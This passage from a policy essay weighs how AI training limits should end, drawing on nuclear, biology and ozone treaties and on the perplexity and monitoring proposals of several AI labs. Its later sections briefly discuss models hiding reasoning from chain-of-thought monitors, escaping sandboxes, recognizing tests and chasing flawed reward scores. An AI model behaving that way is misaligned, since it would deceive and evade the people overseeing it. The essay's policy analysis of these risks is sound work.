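Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, argue that neither of North Korea's reasons met the treaty's standard. Both men helped to negotiate the treaty, so they know what its drafters intended. But under the treaty's wording, the departing state itself decides whether extraordinary events have occurred. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Security Council may judge a state's reasons but can't veto its exit. The Council did very little, mainly because China preferred negotiation and could have vetoed anything stronger. North Korea still has nuclear weapons. The treaty's other members still don't recognize its withdrawal as legally valid, according to Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

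The notice period helped somewhat the first time by giving diplomats three months to start the talks that led to a 1994 agreement, which restrained North Korea's plutonium production for several years. It did not help the second time, when North Korea had already decided to withdraw and nobody with the power to stop it was willing to try.

### New START and the inspections that stopped first

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia from 5 February 2011. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and had seven years to get down to those numbers. The treaty was to last ten years and could be extended by up to five.

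The United States and Russia both met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). But the treaty allowed seven of its ten years for reductions, so without an extension the full limits would have applied for only three years. Phasing in a time-limited cap on AI training would likewise shorten the period when the full cap applies.

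Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts that the first Trump administration held off on extending New START while it sought a three-way deal that included China. President Biden and President Putin agreed to the full five-year extension on 3 February 2021, two weeks after Biden took office and two days before the treaty would have expired. If the treaty had been due to expire a month earlier, it might not have been extended.

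By then the inspections had stopped. The treaty provided for 18 inspections a year and two data exchanges, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. The two governments halted visits in 2020 because of COVID-19. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused. Its Foreign Ministry complained that Western sanctions kept Russian inspectors from flying to the United States, getting transit visas or paying for services, so only the Americans could have carried out inspections, TASS reports. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, according to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit.

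Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* records that the United States called the suspension legally invalid and took countermeasures. Russia promised to respect the main limits anyway and seems to have largely done so, but the evidence is weaker without inspections. Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024. A country can count another's missile silos and submarines by satellite, but an inspector has to look under a missile's nose cone to count the warheads. Limits on AI training are similarly hard to verify, because satellite images can show a data center but not what its chips are computing.

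For more than five of its 15 years, the treaty limited weapons without on-site inspections. The two states could tolerate that for a while because they already knew a great deal about each other's arsenals. A limit on AI training would probably weaken faster without inspections, because a violation could be complete in months and the other side would not have decades of intelligence to rely on.

#### No second extension

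The treaty allowed only one extension. To go past 15 years, the two governments would have needed an amendment or a new treaty, and an amendment had to be ratified in the same way as the original treaty. The US Senate had approved the original by 71 votes to 26, more than the required two-thirds, when relations between the two countries were friendlier.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits informally for one more year, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. A conditional promise without inspections therefore replaced the legal limit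 on the two largest nuclear arsenals, under which inspections had already been suspended.

American officials wanted something different because New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons or China's growing arsenal. Its drafters had foreseen new kinds of long-range weapons but only gave each side the right to raise the issue in a joint commission. China refused to take part in disarmament talks, and there was no replacement when New START ended. The expiry date, which is supposed to help a dissatisfied party get better terms, instead left both sides without the limits they already had. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, has warned that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States if both abandon the old ceiling.

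### The Iran deal's staggered dates

The terms of the July 2015 Iran nuclear deal had different end dates. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions, and the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. A UN arms embargo would last up to five more years, and restrictions on missiles up to eight. The main limit on the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, would last ten years. For 15 years, Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kilograms of it. The IAEA would monitor the production of key centrifuge parts for 20 years and Iran's supply of uranium ore for 25.

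The inspections would have outlasted the limits. Even after Iran was free to enrich more uranium, inspectors would have known how many centrifuges it could build and how much ore it had. Under New START, the limits outlasted the inspections. If an AI treaty followed the Iranian pattern, a ceiling on training might lapse after three years while chip inventories and embedded evaluators stayed for ten, which would give governments some warning of a sudden race.

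Critics of the deal objected to its expiry dates, which they thought would let Iran wait out the limits and then legally build an industrial enrichment program. Trump cited them when he took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Supporters replied that 10 or 15 years of limits were better than none and left time to negotiate further. The deal didn't last long enough to show who was right. The IAEA had found Iran within the main limits until the American withdrawal. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, and by June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month.

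#### Snapback

The most original part of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal was a way to bring back UN sanctions without a vote in favor of them. Any participant could notify the Security Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Normally, a permanent member can protect an ally by vetoing sanctions. Under this rule it could not, and a permanent member that accused another participant could bring the sanctions back by itself.

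This power also had an end date, 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany used it on 28 August, 51 days before they would have lost it. They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to talks. On 19 September the Council failed to pass a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay, and the sanctions came back on the night of 27 September.

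The snapback procedure worked as its designers intended, but the result was poor. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid, so some of Iran's most important trading partners did not intend to enforce the sanctions. Snapback could restore penalties but not inspections or the limits on enrichment. At the 2026 NPT conference, Iran's delegate said that a second American and Israeli war against Iran had begun in February, and the American delegate complained that Iran was refusing inspectors access.

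An earlier attempt to trigger snapback failed in 2020. The United States had left the deal two years before, and nearly all the other members of the Council refused to treat it as a participant. A similar clause for AI should therefore specify whether a party that has left can still use it. An expiring penalty also forces a decision at the last moment, even if talks need longer. The three European governments could either act in August or lose the power in October.

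### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The least formal of the nuclear limits was a halt in testing with no treaty and no agreed inspections. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for one year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. He would renew the halt year by year if the Soviet Union also stopped and the talks made progress on inspections. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in early November and then stopped too.

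Eisenhower extended the halt in nuclear testing to the end of 1959. He then declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. From that point the moratorium had no fixed term, and each side refrained from testing because the other did.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so on 1 September. By early November it had exploded more than 50 bombs, including one of about 50 megatons, still the largest ever. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. President Kennedy concluded that the Soviet Union had been preparing its tests while its diplomats were negotiating.

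This is the clearest rebound among the seven cases. During nearly 34 months without tests, weapons designers accumulated ideas and devices they wanted to try, and the side that prepared in secret gained several months on the side that hadn't. But the moratorium's design only partly explains its collapse. The two powers were in a crisis over Berlin, where the wall had gone up two weeks earlier. France, an American ally that had never joined the moratorium, had been testing since February 1960, which gave the Soviet Union an excuse.

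There was also a dispute about what counted as a test. During the moratorium, American scientists at Los Alamos carried out about 35 experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. The US government considered them laboratory experiments rather than nuclear tests, and outsiders could not have detected them. A pause on AI training would invite similar arguments about whether small runs count.

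The talks eventually produced a permanent limit, although a narrower one. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air, but small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In 1963 they set this dispute aside and banned tests everywhere except underground. The ban held because the negotiators had limited it to tests that each side could detect without inspecting the other, but underground testing continued for decades.

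### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to other DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The pause would last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so the pause had both a condition for ending and a deadline for discussing it.

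The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The attendees, about 140 people and mostly scientists, replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to risk. The most dangerous experiments remained off-limits, while others could go ahead in sealed laboratories or with bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

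Nobody inspected laboratories during the seven-month pause, yet Berg later wrote that everyone had observed it. The circumstances were unusually favorable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people who did them mostly knew one another and depended on public grants. Hardly any money was at stake, since the first biotechnology companies were only beginning to form. The organizers also left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, which made agreement possible in a few days but excluded questions that the public cared about.

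The second pause was longer and concerned gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a virus new abilities. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in their work on making bird flu spread between mammals. The pause lasted a year because governments and scientists needed more time to agree on safety rules.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It set no end date, but the government planned to commission a study of risks and benefits, take advice and adopt a policy. The advisers reported in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. NIH lifted the pause after 38 months, on 19 December 2017, when its parent department put a review process in place.

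The government could enforce the pause easily because it controlled the grants. But privately funded researchers and foreign laboratories could carry on, and NIH exempted about half of the 21 projects it had stopped. A government that restricted only its own spending would have even less effect on frontier AI, which private investors finance.

The new process was also narrow. The review panel examined only a handful of projects in its first years, and during the COVID-19 pandemic scientists and politicians argued bitterly over which experiments it should have covered. The White House wrote a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025 a new president ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again, at least until another policy was ready. The 2014 pause had ended when officials created a review procedure, which did not require them to settle how much risk was acceptable.

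### The Montreal Protocol's moving schedule

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987 and in force since 1989, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, most famously the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. At first the members agreed only to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by 1998. In 1990 they decided to eliminate it by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline for industrialized countries to 1996.

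The Montreal Protocol's process for revising its limits is the most useful model among these bans and treaties. At least every four years, members must reassess the limits in light of new scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Expert panels start work at least a year before each reassessment, so the evidence is ready when the governments meet. Members can then change the schedule for any chemical already listed, which the protocol calls an adjustment. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialized countries voting. The change binds every member after six months, including those that voted against it, without any new ratification.

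Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 members amended the treaty to add hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and were warming the climate. An AI agreement could be divided in the same way, with a quick procedure for lowering a FLOP ceiling and a slower one for covering a new activity, such as inference.

The protocol also gave reluctant countries reasons to join. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. Members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join would lose access to most of the market. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

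Checks rely mainly on each country's own reports, backed by air measurements. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although every country claimed to have stopped making it. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. The violation took around five years to discover, but it could be detected in air samples taken thousands of miles away, and training a model leaves no such trace.

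The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI limit would lack. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, sometimes at a better profit, and the substitutes turned out to be cheaper than expected. The harm from CFCs was measurable, and no country expected CFCs to give it military superiority. A company barred from training a better model can still sell access to its old ones, but no safe replacement offers everything a more capable model would.

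### Which lessons carry over to AI?

| Case | Term | Checks | Review interval | Renewal or ending rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then indefinite | IAEA inspections | 5 years | One majority decision, taken in 1995 | In force; North Korea left; last three reviews failed |
| New START | 10 years | 18 inspections a year until 2020, data exchanges until 2023 | Commission due to meet twice a year | One extension of up to 5 years | Extended in 2021, expired in February 2026 |
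| Iran nuclear deal | 5 to 25 years, depending on the provision | IAEA inspections | 3 months for officials, 2 years for ministers | Limits lapse on set dates; sanctions can return during the first 10 years | US left in 2018; UN sanctions returned in September 2025 |
| Nuclear test moratorium | 1 year, extended, then open | None agreed | Yearly at first | Each government's choice | Collapsed after 34 months; partial ban in 1963 |
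| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Until hazards were better understood | None | One conference, after 7 months | Replaced by agreed safety rules | Observed, then replaced |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | Open | Control of federal grants | None fixed | Ended when a review process was ready | Lifted after 38 months; new suspension in 2025 |
| Montreal Protocol | Indefinite | National reports, measurements of the air | 4 years at most | Continues, with adjustments that bind all members | In force, repeatedly tightened |

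The strongest lesson for AI is that a review should have the power to change the limit. Members of the Montreal Protocol and the NPT both meet regularly and hear from experts. Montreal Protocol members can change a binding schedule by a large majority, while NPT members can produce only a document, which a single government can block. This difference in procedure doesn't depend on the technology, so it should matter for AI too. It can't explain all of the difference between the two treaties, since ozone was also a much easier subject to agree on.

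The lesson about preparing the next set of rules in advance also applies to AI. The pause before Asilomar ended smoothly because the participants left the conference with rules to replace it. New START had a fixed expiry date, but its members held no serious negotiations on a successor in the treaty's last year, and it expired without one. However, the biologists' 60-day pause lasted a year and the federal one lasted more than three, which is reason to doubt that governments could write rules for frontier AI during a six-month pause.

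The time intervals in earlier treaties suit AI poorly, because AI methods improve while a limit is in force. The IAEA still treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, as it did in the 1970s, so a limit on uranium restricts bomb-making about as much after 20 years as it did at the start. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed FLOP ceiling would permit the equivalent of 81 times as much training by the end of one four-year ozone review cycle. A treaty on AI could copy the ozone procedure but would have to run it much faster.

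Trust without inspection may not carry over to AI either. Berg's colleagues kept their promise, but breaking it would have gained them only a scientific paper and would have angered their friends. An AI company that broke a pause might gain a product worth billions of dollars, and a state might gain a military advantage.

Seven cases are also very few, and they were not chosen at random. They are famous, well documented and mostly American. The table is weak evidence that limits without an end date last, even though both treaties still in force have none. If each had an even chance of surviving, both would still be in force one time in four. The table also leaves out two treaties of unlimited duration between the United States and the Soviet Union, a 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses and a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The United States withdrew from the first in 2002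 and from the second in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it. With those two included, two of the four indefinite treaties are still in force.

The table also cannot separate the effects of a treaty's term from those of relations between its members. After invading Ukraine, Russia refused to restart the New START inspections that the pandemic had interrupted, and it would probably have refused however long the treaty was set to last.

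## Should a limit end on a date or on a condition?

A limit on AI training can end on a set date or last until somebody meets a stated requirement. The choice matters most when people disagree about whether the danger has passed, because it determines which side has the burden of proof. Anthropic already has a condition-based limit in force, a voluntary delay of its next pretraining run until Amodei is satisfied with progress. None of the proposals examined below has been implemented.

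### Who has to act, and who has to prove it

Drafters can also give someone the power to extend a date, or set a latest date for a condition.

| How the limit ends | Who must act to keep it going | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Supporters, who need a new law or treaty | Supporters, who must show that the danger remains |
| Date that can be extended | Supporters, who need a renewal vote | Supporters, though a renewal procedure already exists |
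| Condition | Nobody | Developers, who must show that they have met it |
| Condition with a latest date | Nobody until that date, then supporters | Developers until that date, then supporters |

The burden of proof matters a lot when firm evidence is scarce. GPT-6 Astra's testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. A limit that ends only when a model is shown to be safe would stay in place after that answer. If the limit instead ended on a set date unless renewed by a vote, opponents of renewal could use the same answer to argue that nobody had shown the model was dangerous.

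Suppose Congress bans training runs above a certain size, and ten years later 52 of the 100 senators want to keep the ban. If the law lapses after ten years unless renewed, the 48 opponents can end the ban by blocking the renewal bill, which takes only 41 votes. If the law stays in force unless repealed, the ban continues because the opponents need 60 votes to pass a repeal bill. The outcome depends on the law's default whenever between 41 and 59 senators support the ban.

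Something similar happened to the federal ban on many semi-automatic rifles, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year term. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it, as part of a larger gun bill that senators then rejected. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban lapsed that September. If the ban had stayed in force until repealed, its opponents would have had to win a repeal vote in a Senate where a majority had just backed it.

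A treaty may also have no terms on how it ends. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* explains that a state can then withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give a year's notice. Lawyers disagree about which treaties qualify. Humphrey Waldock, who helped draft these rules for the United Nations, proposed in 1963 that disarmament treaties should continue indefinitely, so an AI treaty without an exit clause might be hard to leave lawfully. But the members of any treaty can end it at any time if they all agree. A condition in a treaty between the United States and China would therefore bind either government acting alone, but the two could agree to lift the limit before the condition was met.

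### The case for dates

In *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that governments put end dates on treaties because they often can't tell in advance who will gain most. A permanent deal could lock one of them into a bad bargain, so they choose a limited term and plan to renegotiate once they have seen how the treaty works. Her main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had a 25-year first term. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she tested this idea on a random sample of treaties and found that governments facing more uncertainty were more likely to choose a limited term.

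The United States and China are in this position, since neither can be sure whether a limit on training would help or hurt it relative to the other. A five-year term would cap the harm from guessing wrong. Koremenos also recognizes that renegotiation is burdensome, and that governments need longer terms when an agreement's effects are hard to separate from chance.

Her argument fits AI less well in one respect. Governments can usually repair a disappointing trade or fisheries agreement in the next round of talks. If a limit on AI expired while talks were stalled, and somebody then trained a model that nobody could control, governments might not get another round in which to fix the problem.

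Jacob Gersen makes a similar case for sunset clauses in domestic law. *Temporary Legislation* (2007) argues that legislators should generally prefer temporary laws when they respond to a newly recognized risk, because they know little at the start and will learn during the term. AI training poses this kind of risk. A fixed FLOP ceiling would prevent less and less as training methods improved, but without an end date, companies might still have to complete the compliance paperwork decades later.

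Sunset clauses have often disappointed their supporters. In 1976, Colorado passed the first general sunset law, which closed state agencies unless legislators renewed them. About 35 other states soon copied it, but around a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies. Congress had set 16 surveillance powers in the USA Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Rebecca Kysar argues in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiring tax breaks help politicians raise money, because lobbyists have to return for every renewal. AI companies would have far more at stake in a renewal vote than most of those lobbyists.

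An end date sets a deadline for deciding whether to renew a limit, but it doesn't guarantee a careful examination. Legislators might renew the limit out of habit, or let it lapse because they ran out of time.

### The case for conditions

Stockpiling chips for the end of a limit costs much less when the end date is known. Suppose a company wants 100,000 extra chips ready when a ban on training ends, and keeping them idle costs $2 per chip per hour. If it knows the date, it can take delivery a month early at a cost of about $144 million. If the ban instead has a 10% chance of ending each year, the chips would wait ten years on average, at a cost of about $17.5 billion, and would be obsolete long before then. Uncertainty adds little to the cost if the limit allows inference, because the company can rent out the chips while it waits.

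A condition also gives developers a reason to do the safety work, since that is their only way to end the limit. The incentive is weaker if one company's success would end the limit for the whole industry, because each company may leave the work to the others.

The strongest argument for a condition is that nobody can schedule a scientific discovery. Suppose researchers have a 6.7% chance each year of solving the problem that led to the limit. A ten-year term would then have an even chance of ending before they solved it. To be 90% sure that the term was long enough, the drafters would have to set it at about 33 years, and on average it would continue for 20 years after the problem was solved. A condition could end the limit as soon as the researchers succeeded, but only if someone could tell that they had.

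### Pachocki's common limits

The most detailed proposal from an AI company comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity as a common measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 2 predicts as well, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

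OpenAI's Pachocki proposes that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he wants an industry standard to set the first limit and the milestones for passing it, and eventually a series of limits. But he named no first limit or start date, as Business Standard points out.

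Pachocki's figures give some idea of where a first limit might go. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. The Free Press Journal reports that he expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. To stop developers before that range, the first limit would have to be set at a loss above 0.70.

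#### Can perplexity be measured?

A developer can measure its own progress precisely if it keeps using the same test. Comparing developers is harder, partly because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one developer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, they will report losses of 0.80 and 1.00 per token. They could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the passage's length in bytes, as Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests.

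Microsoft was able to compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same test set. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Diario TI notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, because the test data comes from the company's internal code. An enforceable limit would need a test set that an outside observer holds and developers can't train on.

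Better pretraining methods don't weaken a limit on perplexity the way they weaken a FLOP ceiling, because they lower a model's loss, and therefore its perplexity, even when the FLOP count stays the same. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, calling perplexity much better than compute alone. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a ceiling at that level would have missed them, though some were smaller models.

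#### Can developers game it?

Developers could easily stay within a limit on loss while making their models more capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. He replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and published Anthropic's own loss curve. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he also compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

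| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

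Kaplan also warns that a measure becomes easier to manipulate once people use it as a target. A developer near the limit could leave out training data that resembles the test set, which would keep the reported loss high while the model improved elsewhere. The developer could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks would be bad for safety because flawed reward systems can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

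According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki had already acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. Pachocki's proposal also includes "other measurements", so Kaplan's examples refute a limit based on loss alone but not the whole plan. Kaplan would add capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor.

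The limits would also need to be unevenly spaced. Pachocki says that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, and that near this minimum, smaller reductions in loss will mean larger leaps in intelligence. If each limit were 0.05 below the last, every step would allow a larger leap than the one before.

#### Could the milestone stay out of reach?

"A successor to chain-of-thought monitors" could mean any new monitoring tool, including a bad one. To make it a usable condition, drafters would have to specify what the tool must catch, how often, and on which models. They could have outside teams plant sabotage attempts and count how many the monitor missed, but a model's own attempts might be harder to spot than planted ones.

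Monitoring may also get harder as models improve. Kaplan says stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought when asked. Still, he thinks independent monitors could keep catching specific kinds of misconduct, such as sandbox escapes, if developers improved the monitors in proportion to the models. Pachocki doubts research on monitoring can keep up with a full acceleration in pretraining. His limit would stop pretraining from advancing while researchers caught up.

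Developers would disagree about how demanding the milestone should be. With a limit at 0.75, Microsoft could keep improving its base model from 0.819, while OpenAI, already at about 0.76, would have to stop almost immediately. Companies that are behind would benefit from a demanding milestone, while the leader would benefit from an easy one, so agreeing on the milestone could be harder than agreeing on the metric.

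### Altman and Brockman's moving limit

In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose a limit on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit would never entirely go away, but it could rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment grew, and as people became more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

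Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it. Someone who accepts this shouldn't agree to any rule that lifts the limit completely once researchers have solved alignment.

The essay doesn't explain how to measure the gap between AI and people. OpenAI calls perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts tokens, its closest approximation of a model's IQ. But Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models predict tokens better than people do. By that measure, AI passed people years ago, when it was still much worse than they were at most jobs. A broader comparison would have to weigh tasks at which AI is far ahead against tasks at which it is behind, and the answer would depend on the weights.

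The provision about human capabilities could also become circular. If it counts what people can do with AI's help, every better model makes people more capable and so raises the limit on the next one. Drafters could prevent this by testing people without AI, but unaided human ability changes so slowly that the provision would barely change the limit.

Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit. The essay sets no first level and names nobody to verify compliance. It leaves society to make the final decision about how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but gives no procedure for doing so. The proposal is so far closer to a principle for choosing a condition than to a testable one.

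### MIRI's conditions

Scher and colleagues suggest several signs that the world might be ready to lift their ban: a long record of solved alignment problems, an expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, controls against misuse, and a joint project that all parties could monitor.

The joint project is the easiest of these conditions to check, because it either exists or doesn't. But its existence would show only that governments had agreed to cooperate, not that they knew how to build superintelligence safely. Outside teams can partly measure misuse controls by trying to get around them. The controls will never stop every attempt, so somebody has to decide how many successful attacks are acceptable.

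A record of solved problems is more informative, and harder to fake if outsiders choose the problems. But researchers can build that record only on models that are safe enough to study, and Scher and colleagues themselves expect much harder problems to appear only once models are so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. Ten years of success with weaker models would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the same methods work on superintelligence. Under the consensus condition, experts are supposed to judge whether they would.

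Whether a consensus exists depends on the question and on who answers it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If "consensus" meant a majority who put the risk below 10%, these respondents had already reached it, even though alignment was unsolved. If it meant that 95% of alignment researchers put the risk below 1%, a small group of pessimists could keep the ban in place forever. Governments could also choose experts who would give the answer they wanted.

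Requiring every condition to be met at once makes a permanent ban more likely. Suppose there are four conditions, each with a 70% chance of being met within 20 years. If they were independent, the chance of meeting all four would be 24%. The real chance is probably higher, because a breakthrough in alignment would make consensus and a joint project easier. People who see less danger than MIRI's researchers see have good reason to want a more precise test before they sign.

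### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Most of the conditions above would end an existing limit, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty in which a condition could start one. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under close oversight, including audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

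This condition is the least likely to stop the whole field for decades, because it applies to a particular project. A company that failed an audit could fix the problem or drop the model and train a different one. Work could also continue where auditors found no serious danger, so the condition would hold back much less work than a general ban.

But the audits aren't yet reliable enough to depend on so heavily. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a test can greatly affect a model's score. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations can't currently certify that a system is safe.

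Scholefield and colleagues also describe a dispute over what a test result should prove. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to do so, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make biological weapons. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own AI treaty, would instead require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. If auditors can't reach a conclusion, training would continue under Righetti's approach but stop under Miotti and Wasil's. The treaty would have to specify which rule applies, because the phrase "unacceptable risk" leaves that open.

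A developer could also keep applying until an audit passed it by mistake. Suppose auditors miss a serious flaw one time in ten, and a paused developer makes small changes and applies again every month. If none of the changes fixes the flaw and the audits are independent, the developer has a 72% chance of passing within a year. Auditors could reduce this risk by refusing a new audit until the developer had explained why it failed the last one and what it had changed since.

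Models can distort the results too. Kaplan reports that larger recent Claude models did better on an automated test for misalignment, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). He cautions that models have also become better at recognizing tests, a problem testers had with Astra, so an audit that ends a pause needs other evidence.

### Adding a latest date

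A latest end date would prevent a badly written condition from keeping a limit in place forever. It would also bring back the incentive to wait that a fixed date creates. Suppose a ten-year ban can end early if developers complete a safety program that takes two years. After year eight, a developer that hasn't started the program would have no reason to, because the ban would end before it could finish.

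Drafters could avoid this by having the latest date change the limit instead of ending it. If nobody had met the condition after ten years, the ceiling might rise by one modest step, with the same condition attached to the next. Developers would gain something by waiting, but much less than by doing the safety work. Alternatively, the date could force a vote in which the limit stayed unless a majority chose to lift it. The limit would then survive deadlock, which ended the American rifle ban, and an outdated limit would be easier to repeal than if repeal needed 60 votes in the Senate.

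For a limit of a few months, a date is probably better. Agreeing on a condition and testing it could take longer than the limit, and a mistake would usually make the limit only a few months too long or too short. For a limit meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe, a lapse caused by deadlock would be much more dangerous, so the case for keeping the limit until developers meet a condition is stronger. But that case depends on writing a condition that developers could meet, and none of the four proposals has yet specified one precisely enough to test.

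## How often should a limit be reviewed, and who decides on renewal?

Whether a limit ends on a date or on a condition, someone has to check regularly that its ceiling still prevents what the drafters meant to prevent. A ceiling in FLOP weakens every month as training methods improve, so how often it should be reviewed depends mainly on how fast they improve.

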